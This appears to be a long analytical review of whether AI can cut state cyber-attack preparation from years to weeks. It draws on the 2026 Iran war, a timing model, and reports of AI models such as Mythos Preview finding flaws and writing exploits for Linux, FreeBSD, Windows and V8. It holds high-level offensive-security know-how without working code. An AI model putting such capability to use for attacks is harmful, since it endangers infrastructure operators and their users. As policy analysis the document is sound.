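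Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that the limits of cyber operations are limits of human capacity, such as how fast analysts can study targets and how many campaigns a team can run at once. They write that full cyber campaigns "could soon unfold within days", the boldest claim about time in any of these works. Bahrami's employer, Dreadnode, builds AI hacking agents, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

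The prediction of preparation in days rests on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every seven months. The trend is therefore evidence of how much of a campaign an agent could handle alone, but little evidence of how long the campaign would last. An agent that can do a month of human work in an hour might still have to wait three weeks for the plant's contractor to log in.

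Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that the public record contains no complete example of a strategic campaign run with AI. Their best evidence of speed is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In June 2025, for instance, hackers reportedly erased data at Bank Sepah four days after Israeli airstrikes began. But the attackers reportedly already had deep access to the bank. Bahrami and colleagues define speed as being ready to act soon after the order comes, and they count prepositioned attacks as fast, so an operation can qualify even after years of preparation.

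They also suggest using AI to keep prepositioned attacks ready. A system could monitor the target for changes, keep several routes into it open and replace any that stopped working. This would make it easier to hold an attack in reserve, but it wouldn't help a state gain access in the first place. It might encourage states to start preparing earlier and hold more targets at risk.

### Time lost to organisation

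If operators have to wait for permission or for a specialist, faster hacking may save them little time. Neslony thinks such waits explain much of why American operations are slow. He began his career as an NSA operator and tool developer, then commanded cyber units and directed military cyber policy at the White House. In his view, US Cyber Command inherited the NSA's patient intelligence culture, which suits spies who want to stay inside a network for years but is less useful to a commander trying to rescue a hostage who is about to be moved.

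The command's main force has about 6,200 people in 135 teams. Many of these people can only run ready-made tools. Others know particular tools and enemy networks very well but can't write new code or adapt an exploit to an unfamiliar system. Neslony thinks only dozens of people can build and change tools during an operation, which probably means fewer than one per team. When a ready-made tool doesn't fit the target, the operation stalls, presumably until one of those few people is free.

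Approvals cause further delay, because senior officials far from the operation have to sign off on every significant action. Special operations teams often include a controller who can call in airstrikes under rules that commanders have set beforehand. Neslony wants cyber operators to have similar authority, with only some operations going to higher headquarters for approval.

His plan uses AI mainly to make up for the shortage of experts. Experts would build their methods into AI agents, which could carry out reconnaissance, check that access still works and choose tools. Ordinary operators could then run operations that now need an expert. His precedent is Pegasus, the Israeli company NSO Group's phone spyware, which let average operators do a difficult kind of hacking.

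Maschmeyer instead attributes the slowness to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Neslony accepts that this describes how Cyber Command has worked, but says it is "not a law of physics". He thinks the trade-off comes from building the force around the majority of operators, since the elite few can already deliver all three at once. He argues that it would disappear if AI spread the elite's skills through the force.

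He names no operation in which the elite achieved this, and secrecy may prevent him from doing so. A bigger problem is that Maschmeyer studied Russian operations against Ukraine, which didn't need American approval. Sandworm took about four months to prepare its 2022 attack on the Ukrainian grid, in the middle of a war. A shortage of experts could explain some of that time, as Bateman's account suggests, but American red tape can't. Bahrami and colleagues think the trade-off exists because people can't handle so much complexity at once. They expect AI to reduce the trade-off but leave open whether AI can remove it altogether.

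Neslony also doesn't measure how much time approvals and staff shortages add. The dispute over Glowing Symphony is the clearest public example of such a delay, but its length is unknown. His 30-minute target assumes operators start with the access and partners they already have, so it doesn't cover breaking into a guarded factory from scratch.

Cyber Command has started to adopt some of what he wants. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command received its first dedicated funding for AI programmes in 2026. It is testing commercial models and building systems that let operators switch between them. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said it would use the strongest models available from any vendor or country, including Chinese ones if operators wanted them. The command hopes to speed up operations and process large volumes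 of intelligence.

Novotny ruled out letting AI systems operate without a human in the loop. This needn't slow operations much if a person only has to approve a few important steps, but the agents will spend much of their time waiting if someone has to review every move. Former military leaders told Axios that the bigger challenge is how quickly the command can put the models to use. Buchanan had the same doubt about governments in general.

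The government may also make up for its staff shortage by hiring companies. A 2026 US memo opened some government cyber operations to private firms and, according to a Just Security article, does not exclude AI agents. Contractors could add capacity faster than the military can train people, but the government would still have to decide what they may attack.

### What it would take to get to weeks

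Suppose a campaign takes 100 weeks. The attackers spend 60 weeks on ten rounds of reconnaissance and intrusion, 25 on building and testing the attack, and 15 waiting for approvals and scarce specialists. With these invented numbers, cutting the total to a few weeks would be hard because AI would have to shorten all three parts drastically.

If AI cut each round from six weeks to two days, the ten rounds would take about three weeks. If building and testing then took two weeks and waiting took one, the campaign would take six weeks. But even with everything else this fast, it would take 20 weeks if the attackers still had to wait 15 weeks, or 29 weeks if building and testing still took 25.

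The strong claim requires almost every part of the work to take less time. Faster intrusion has the most support, from Buchanan, Sulmeyer and the researchers who expect large groups of agents. Neslony makes a reasonable case that the United States could wait less. Faster building and testing has the least support. Sulmeyer expects only modest gains at the effect stage. Neslony, in the same article where he calls his AI reforms achievable with current technology, still lists Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid as the kind of operation that takes months or years to develop.

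A government that wants to act quickly could choose an effect that needs less development. Sandworm did this in 2015, when it opened circuit breakers with the grid operators' own control software. Preparation in weeks is therefore more plausible for a blackout of a few hours than for damage as subtle as Stuxnet's, provided that the attackers can gain access quickly.

### A disabling first strike

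The most ambitious version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might be so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be launched in return. In Mitre's version, the attack completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate by cyber means.

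Mitre asks senators to imagine an AI company whose next model can supply the equivalent of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He also supposes that the capability appears suddenly, which would leave rivals little time to prepare. These assumptions remove the shortage of skilled labour. The attacker would still need a way into every system the rival would use to strike back, since a single surviving unit on an isolated network might be enough for retaliation. The attacker would also need confidence that everything would work at once, without being able to rehearse the full attack.

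Mitre presents all this as a possibility. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave on the subject, notes that no such weapon existed at the time. His testimony also gives a reason for doubt, since he says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than being first to a breakthrough. A state could have the best model and still be slow to use it, which is what Neslony fears about his own side.

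Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, holds a more modest view. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he describes the advantage of moving first as significant but perishable. A state that moves first can fix its own software and preposition exploits in its rivals' systems, to deter them rather than defeat them in a sudden attack. Danzig doubts that AGI will arrive all at once and displace everything else, and expects AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others.

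RAND also published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, in which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race for AGI, driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would put the United States at serious risk. They propose making the country's AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, much as the nuclear powers made their forces harder to destroy during the Cold War.

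How long a state's lead in AI lasts matters as much as how large it is. In *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, Krishnan (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. He argues that hacking tools once took years or decades to spread from the leading states to everyone else, and that AI cuts this to a single cycle of model releases. A state with an 18-month lead will lose it before it can attack if a first strike takes two years to prepare, but if preparation takes six weeks, even a six-month lead leaves more than four months to strike.

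## The case that access and knowledge of the target will still take months or years

The main reason to doubt that preparation for a cyber attack will fall to weeks is that some of the delays don't depend on how fast the attackers work. *More Espionage than Firepower* (Tuncdogan, 2026), the Modern War Institute article with the fictional munitions plant, explains where many of these delays come from. It doesn't discuss AI, so how many of them AI could remove remains an open question.

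### Why late starters struggle

Tuncdogan thinks cyber retaliation is closer to espionage than to the instant firepower it is often described as, because its most serious effects usually depend on months or years of groundwork before a crisis. A state that starts after a war has begun must do the same work against defenders who are already looking for intruders, so its attacks are likely to arrive late and achieve little.

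Attackers sometimes have to wait for a vulnerability to appear, for instance when the target installs a new component. Other flaws are too minor to use until attackers can combine several. Tuncdogan calls every difficult intrusion an innovation problem. He thinks a state solves such problems better if it has major technology companies at home and engineers who have worked on the relevant code.

AI weakens this part of his argument. Attackers who can find flaws on demand have less need to wait for one to turn up, and a model with detailed knowledge of a product's code could replace some of the engineers. But attackers still have to find out which servers the plant's contractor uses and whom its engineers trust, because no model has that information in advance.

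### The 2026 war with Iran

Tuncdogan's main evidence comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Both sides had experienced hackers, but the United States and Israel had also spent years building access inside Iran, so they could use it immediately.

The best-known example is the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Kang and Mednick (2026), in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, quote a person briefed on the operation, who said Israel had been able to access almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. According to press reports cited in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026), the attackers also disrupted the mobile phone network nearby, so Khamenei's guards couldn't receive a warning.

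Israeli officials describe a much larger effort in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). After Israel and Iran exchanged cyberattacks about five years earlier, Israel's military hackers broke into thousands of Iranian systems, including payment platforms and databases of leaders' crisis shelters. "Everything that can be breached we tried to breach," one officer said. Israel also recruited spies inside the regime.

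The access was most valuable at the start of the attack. About four hours in, Iran shut down its internet nationwide. Uren suspects this is a general limit on wartime hacking, since a more effective campaign gives the victim more reason to take drastic measures. Attackers who are still preparing when the bombing starts may therefore lose their connection to the target.

Iran's own response started slowly. On 11 March, an attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, an American medical technology company. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, an assessment by the security company SentinelOne, reports that a hacker persona claimed the attack through a website that the US Justice Department ties to Iran's intelligence ministry. The attackers needed at most 11 days if they broke in after the war started. If they were already inside, the attack is an example of prepositioning.

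Attacks on industrial equipment followed. An Iranian-affiliated group has disrupted controllers at American water, energy and government sites since at least March, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and other US agencies. By July the agencies had found changes that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. In December, Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reported that a group called CyberAv3ngers had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging safety computers, and that its targets now included British utilities.

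Much of this fits Tuncdogan's account, because the attacks became more serious over several months. The Hacker News reported in December that, nine months into the war, the hackers were still targeting exposed industrial systems. These systems aren't hardened, so even a quick attack on them would be poor evidence for the strong claim.

### Other explanations for Iran's slow start

Iran may have held back on purpose. Tuncdogan accepts that this partly explains why there was no spectacular attack on the United States, where much of the public opposed the war and a lethal cyberattack might have changed their minds. But he doubts that fear of escalation restrained Iran's hackers against Israel, because Iran was already firing missiles at the country.

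The war also damaged Iran's ability to attack. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, suggests that air strikes and the internet blackout may have knocked out the infrastructure Iran's hackers used. International connectivity began to return only after 88 days. Israel says it hit the Revolutionary Guards' cyber headquarters on 4 March, but how much difference this made is unclear, according to *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

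Damage to Iran's forces is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because its attacks would start weak and grow stronger whether it had to rebuild those forces or start its preparations from scratch. CSIS does agree with Tuncdogan that serious destructive capabilities take months or longer to prepare, because attackers must tailor them closely to the target.

Secrecy could hide some successful attacks. *‘There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported’* (Klepper, 2026) describes a text message that offered Israelis fleeing a missile strike a link to information about bomb shelters but led them to spyware. Israel's cyber chief said that Iranian attacks had nearly tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian cyberattacks on Israel have nearly tripled cyber chief says*, but a count of attacks is weak evidence of their effects. Israel would struggle to hide a long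 blackout in a major city, though it could keep the theft of a database secret.

Iran also had access to some targets before the war. In early February, hackers linked to its intelligence ministry were inside a US bank, a US airport and the Israeli operation of an American software supplier. SentinelOne warns that nobody knows what this access was originally for. Iran may have wanted it only for spying, or it may have lacked the tools and knowledge to use it for a destructive attack. The second possibility would support Tuncdogan, because it would mean that attackers still have much to do after they get in before they can cause damage.

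Iran had time to prepare too, because eight months passed between its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025 and the next round of fighting. The impact of cyber operations was "markedly limited" in the 12-day war as well, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025). Perhaps Iran didn't use the time to prepare, Israel's defences were too good, or eight months wasn't enough.

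Israel held its access for years, but that doesn't mean it needed years to get it. An intruder who broke into a camera in one afternoon in 2021 and was still there in 2026 would have had five years of access. Kang and Mednick report that many cameras are trivially easy to hack, and that sanctions leave Iranians relying on old systems and pirated software.

The war is therefore good evidence that access obtained in advance is valuable on the first day, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a state could obtain that access if it hurried. The hacked cameras also only had to supply information for the killing of Khamenei, because missiles did the damage. A state that wants to stop a production line with a cyberattack must also gain control of the equipment.

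### Steps that faster computing doesn't obviously shorten

AI can't shorten some delays because they depend on other people's timetables. The contractor who services the munitions plant's machines may log in only once a month, and a program that attackers want to tamper with may receive an update only once a quarter.

However, AI can help attackers watch many routes at once. Suppose each route takes 18 weeks on average to open and is equally likely to open in any week. With ten independent routes, the average wait for the first to open falls to about 1.8 weeks. But the routes aren't independent if, for example, the plant lets all its contractors in during the same annual shutdown. Each extra route also adds a risk of discovery. If that risk is 5 percent per route, the chance that defenders notice at least one of the ten is about 40 percent.

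AI may also persuade people to act sooner. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. If a clerk used to fall for one message in ten, attackers would now need about two attempts on average instead of ten. This helps most with getting the first foothold, but it doesn't help an attacker who is waiting for an engineer to visit.

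Learning a target's habits also takes time. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Khamenei and his closest advisers met almost every week, and that Israel had monitored their meetings for much of the previous year. Observing ten weekly meetings takes ten weeks, however fast the computers are. If a factory changes what it produces once a month, observing several changes takes months.

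An intruder can avoid a long period of observation by copying old records, if they contain what the intruder needs to know. A year of maintenance logs, for example, can be copied in a day. AI then makes the records much quicker to use. Experts told Kang and Mednick that finding people and vehicles in surveillance footage used to take teams of analysts weeks or months, and that AI can now do it in real time. This is the clearest example from the war of AI shortening the time needed to understand a target, though Israel had to gain access to the cameras first.

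Recruiting an insider is slow because the recruiter must find someone with the right access and a motive, then win that person's trust without alerting the employer. An insider can be worth the wait because, as Kang and Mednick note, a single one can compromise even a surveillance system on a network isolated from the internet.

North Korea's partial substitute is to get its own people hired. CSIS describes operatives who use AI to create false identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do three or four remote jobs at once. This would be harder at a munitions plant, which presumably checks its engineers' backgrounds and needs them on site. One of the plant's software suppliers might be easier to join, but the attackers would still have to wait for a vacancy, an interview and a start date, and a new employee may not get useful permissions for months.

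Machines with no outside connection are a more basic obstacle. Tuncdogan's fictional plant keeps its weapon designs on a few computers in a restricted room, with no link to any other network. AI might work out which contractor will enter the room next, but it can't carry anything inside. At Natanz, spies and unwitting staff carried the malware in on thumb drives.

The main reply is that many industrial systems are much less isolated. The FBI and its partners found attackers reaching controllers directly over the internet, and in one case through the victims' modems. Such access helps attackers against careless owners. But if a room has no outside connection, someone still has to go there, or the attackers have to compromise a device before its owner takes it inside.

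Testing an effect on real equipment takes time because attackers have to install the equipment and watch it run, as Stuxnet's makers did with centrifuges. Iranian-affiliated hackers seem to have needed less. They copied the programs from their victims' controllers before changing them. At one American site, the altered program kept the normal process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. AI could presumably read such a program faster than a person, then test changes on the same model of controller or in a simulation.

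A simulation leaves out whatever its makers don't know about. Trend Micro, a security company, points out that a real plant has mechanical processes that no controller governs and steps that depend on people. Disabling an alarm is easier than causing the dangerous condition it warns of. SentinelOne suggests judging claims of industrial sabotage on a six-level scale. The lower levels include being able to see a control screen, and the top level is a verified physical or safety consequence. A government that orders a subtle attack needs good reason to expect it to reach the top level, and for a complicated process this may still require a physical test.

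Lastly, attackers often move slowly so that defenders won't notice them, as Volt Typhoon did. Criminals don't have this constraint and can move much faster. Uren cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders took half an hour on average to move from their first machine to another part of the network, down from 48 minutes a year earlier and almost 100 minutes in 2021. One group that targets law firms tries to copy data out within four minutes. Uren attributes only part of the long-term trend to AI.

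A saboteur who needs weeks to study a production line must stay undetected for that long, whereas thieves who need only an hour can tolerate being discovered the next day. The best counterargument is Sulmeyer's suggestion that AI could help intruders blend in, though he didn't estimate how much time this would save. A state could also choose an attack it can launch as soon as it gets in, so that later discovery would matter less. That would work better for wiping computers than for quietly reducing a factory's output.

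### How much time a partial speed-up saves

Suppose preparation takes T weeks and AI makes a share p of it s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the new total is:

T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to argue that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence. However large s becomes, the total never falls below T × (1 − p).

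The table applies the formula to an invented campaign of 104 weeks. In the third column, AI speeds up only the work on exploits, making it 16 times faster. In the fourth, AI makes everything except approvals ten times faster. The last column is the same as the fourth, except that 18 of the 36 weeks inside the network are waiting time that AI can't shorten.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Exploits 16 times faster | All but approvals 10 times faster | Same, with 18 weeks of fixed waiting |
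|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reconnaissance | 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Entry | 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Work inside the network | 36 | 36 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| Building and testing the effect | 24 | 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Approvals | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 104 | 96.5 | 17.6 | 33.8 |

If exploit work takes eight weeks of a two-year preparation, 96 weeks would remain even if AI supplied every exploit instantly but sped up nothing else. Eight weeks does not seem too short, given RAND's median of 22 days to write one exploit, although finding the flaws could take longer.

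Speeding up nearly everything cuts the total sharply, to 17.6 weeks, or about four months. That is still more than a few weeks, and approvals now account for almost half of it. A government in a hurry could probably shorten them. If they took one week, the total would be 10.6 weeks.

The fixed waiting is harder to get rid of. In the last column, p is 0.75 because AI speeds up only 78 of the 104 weeks, so the total can't fall below 26 weeks however fast the AI is. Making the AI a hundred times faster than people, rather than ten, would only reduce the total from 33.8 weeks to 26.8. Attackers would save slightly more, reducing the total to 25.7 weeks, if they kept the slower AI but found that half of the supposedly fixed waiting was ordinary work it could speed up.

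These calculations assume that AI makes building and testing ten times faster, which is optimistic. If 12 of those 24 weeks were physical tests that could not be sped up, the total in the last column would rise from 33.8 weeks to 44.6. The calculations also assume that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. That is too pessimistic, because a state can often start building an attack while it is still extending its access, or seek approval while its hackers work.

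The answer depends on how much of the preparation time is waiting that computing can't remove. Suppose approvals take one week and AI makes everything else except this fixed waiting 20 times faster. Preparation then takes 5.8 weeks if there is no fixed waiting and 22.9 weeks if there are 18 weeks of it, so the strong claim is true only in the first case.

Public accounts of past operations don't separate waiting from working, so nobody outside the agencies can say which figure is closer. Sandworm's 2022 attack on the Ukrainian grid gives a rough upper limit for one kind of target. The attack came about four months after the first known sign of the intruders, so fixed waiting in that period lasted at most about 17 weeks, and probably much less because the attackers also had a lot of work to do. Attackers could wait much longer to get into a munitions plant with a sealed design room and one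 maintenance visit a year.

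## Can AI supply working exploits on demand?

AI can now supply working exploits within days for some of the most widely used software, including up-to-date browsers. Public evidence is much weaker for industrial controllers, phones attacked remotely, and hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines on a shared computer.

"On demand" means attackers can name a product and expect a working exploit for it within days. At the munitions plant, for example, they would need one for whichever remote-login product the contractor uses. Finding a flaw somewhere among a thousand programs is much easier, and many published results measure that instead.

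### How machines look for flaws

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer for a video player might take an ordinary video file, change a few bytes, play it, and repeat millions of times. If a change makes the player run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further.

Fuzzing takes few resources, but it often misses flaws that only a rare input triggers. Suppose a program misbehaves only when one 32-bit number in a file has a particular value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer that tries a thousand random ones per second will take about 50 days on average to hit the right one.

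Symbolic analysis would find that number almost immediately. It treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out the conditions the input must satisfy for the program to reach a given line of code. A solver then looks for a value that satisfies them. But programs have too many possible routes to check them all. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row produce more than a billion routes, and a real program can contain many thousands of decisions.

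An agent built on a language model works more like a human researcher. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where the programmer made a mistake, and runs the program to test it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's setup. The model first rates each file by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examine different files, starting with the highest-rated, and another copy checks their reports and discards the trivial ones.

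Reading code can reveal flaws that random testing misses. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video-processing program, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Two parts of the program stored the same number in spaces of different sizes. Ordinary videos never contain a number large enough for this to matter, and fuzzers, which make small random changes to ordinary videos, almost never produce one.

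Agents do best when a computer can check their answers. Standard tools can detect when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, so an agent can prove that it has found such a flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that an earlier model's 112 reports to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were all correct. Mythos Preview also finds many logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, but these reports are harder to verify because the flaws don't cause a crash.

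### From artificial programs to real ones

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven computer systems attacked each other's software and repaired their own without human help, mostly by combining fuzzing with symbolic analysis. The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem then played against human teams in the final of the DEF CON hacking contest and came last.

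The machines in the 2016 contest produced working exploits, but only for small programs that the organisers had written for the event. These programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that accepted seven kinds of request, compared with more than three hundred for Linux.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in programs totalling about 54 million lines of code, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Seven automated systems had to find the flaws, prove they were real and repair them. The scoring favoured quick patches and accurate analysis.

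Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, or 68 percent. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, so articles from the time, such as one in Cybersecurity Dive, give rates of 77 and 61 percent.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The maintainers of one C program found and fixed theirs at about the same time. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18. All 11 were for Java programs, according to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides kept by Trail of Bits, the company that came second.

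DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task covers more than finding flaws, because a patch or a correct assessment of somebody else's bug report also counts as a task. According to DARPA's slides, total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws that the teams found gives about $5,000 per flaw. That figure is too high for a single system, because the seven teams often paid to find the same flaw.

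An attacker's job differs from this contest in several ways. The systems had the source code of every program, whereas much of the software in a factory is closed-source. They also knew how to build and run each program, while an attacker may not know which version the target has or how its staff have set it up. Most importantly, a system could prove a flaw existed by triggering it, usually with a crash, without having to take control of anything.

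Meanwhile, Big Sleep, an agent from Google's DeepMind and Project Zero teams, had begun finding flaws outside contests. In 2024 it found an exploitable memory flaw that fuzzing had missed in a development version of the SQLite database. In 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The agent could find flaws in heavily tested code, but Google was using it to get them fixed, not to produce finished exploits.

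### From a crash to control

Attackers who can crash a program usually need to do much more work to control it. Operating systems shuffle the location of their code in memory, so attackers who can overwrite memory don't know what they are overwriting. They may need a second flaw to reveal the layout. Browsers also run each web page in a sandbox, a restricted compartment, so an attacker who takes over the page still can't touch the user's files. A complete attack often has to chain several flaws.

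AI was poor at writing working exploits until 2026. In early March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. But when Anthropic asked the model to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Both models attacked a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over a user's computer.

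Carlini and colleagues announced this and many other results on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. Ben Buchanan spoke highly of the model on ChinaTalk, but he is one of Carlini's co-authors, so his opinion isn't independent evidence.

The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The bug let an attacker crash machines over the network. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but the total is the better measure of cost because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

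Its most complete attack was on FreeBSD, a related operating system. The model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit for it in several hours, with no human help after the initial request. The exploit lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that shares files in a certain way. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because none of the standard protections against this kind of flaw applied to that piece of code.

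In nearly a dozen cases, the model also chained together two to four flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Intruders who have reached one machine often need this kind of exploit.

Some of the best data on how long exploits take to write come from flaws that were already public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. Carlini and colleagues describe two of these exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

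The exploit developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so half a day is 44 times faster. The comparison is rough, because Ablon and Bogart's data covered many kinds of products and Anthropic chose which two exploits to describe. Even so, the time needed to write an exploit for flaws of this kind has fallen from weeks to hours.

### Where hardening stopped Mythos Preview

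Defences did stop the model in some of the April tests. It found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but Linux's layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail also need a network permission that most hardened machines don't give ordinary users.

Mythos Preview also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a hypervisor, the software cloud companies rely on to stop one customer's virtual machine from interfering with another's. The flaw let a virtual machine write into the memory of the computer hosting it, and an attacker could easily use it to cause a crash.

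A broader test better indicates the odds of success against an arbitrary program. Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds. It gained full control over what the program did next in ten cases, or about one entry point in 700. More attempts per entry point would presumably have raised that number. But attackers who had to get into one particular program from this collection, with only one run per entry point, would probably have failed.

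Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that only make an attacker's work tedious will weaken, because a model can do such work quickly. They expect defences that impose a hard barrier to stay useful. It isn't always obvious in advance which kind a defence is. In April the protections against remote attacks on Linux looked like a hard barrier, but by October they had failed in one configuration.

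### Measuring exploitation on known flaws

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos Preview did on two new benchmarks from university researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model receives the vulnerable version and the patch that later fixed it, and the benchmark tracks how far the model gets towards running code of its choice. David Brumley, who led the Mayhem team in 2016, is one of ExploitBench's two creators.

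Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model produced one under the same conditions. The exploits had to defeat V8's internal sandbox but not the outer sandbox that protects the rest of the computer, so a successful exploit gave control of only a browser tab.

For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits depended partly on luck. Reliability matters to states because a failed attempt can crash the target's machine and alert its defenders. Seunghyun Lee, the benchmark's other creator, had once discussed the same approach with another expert and dismissed it as too complicated.

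ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, Linux and many other programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them within a limit of two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. That is 17 percent, but many of the flaws can't give an attacker control. By the benchmark's rough estimate, about 65 percent can, which would put the success rate at about 27 percent. The researchers had switched off several standard protections, so the rate would be lower on a well-configured machine.

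Both benchmarks provide source code. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model needed it. An N-day is a flaw that the software's maker has disclosed and patched but that still exists on machines without the update. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the model had to compare the compiled files before and after each patch to work out what had changed.

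The AI crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 flaws and used eight of those 18 to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. These eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. In a similar test on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, it also produced eight exploits, the first in under an hour and all of them in roughly 12 hours.

Closed source code therefore slows AI less than one might expect, at least when a patch points to the flaw. Carlini and colleagues say the model also found previously unknown flaws in closed software, including firmware flaws that gave control of smartphones. They couldn't give details in April because the makers hadn't fixed the flaws yet.

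### How much of the jump is real

Most of these results come from Anthropic, which profits if people believe its models are powerful. The most thorough outside review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

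Most of those benchmarks test exploitation. Epoch found no good benchmark for discovery, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had disclosed. In April 2026 the number was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. Mozilla patched 271 Firefox flaws that the model had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, but Epoch doesn't say how many are in its count.

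A better model is only one possible explanation for this surge. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage for Glasswing, so organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in code the model has been shown is easier than finding it in a large project.

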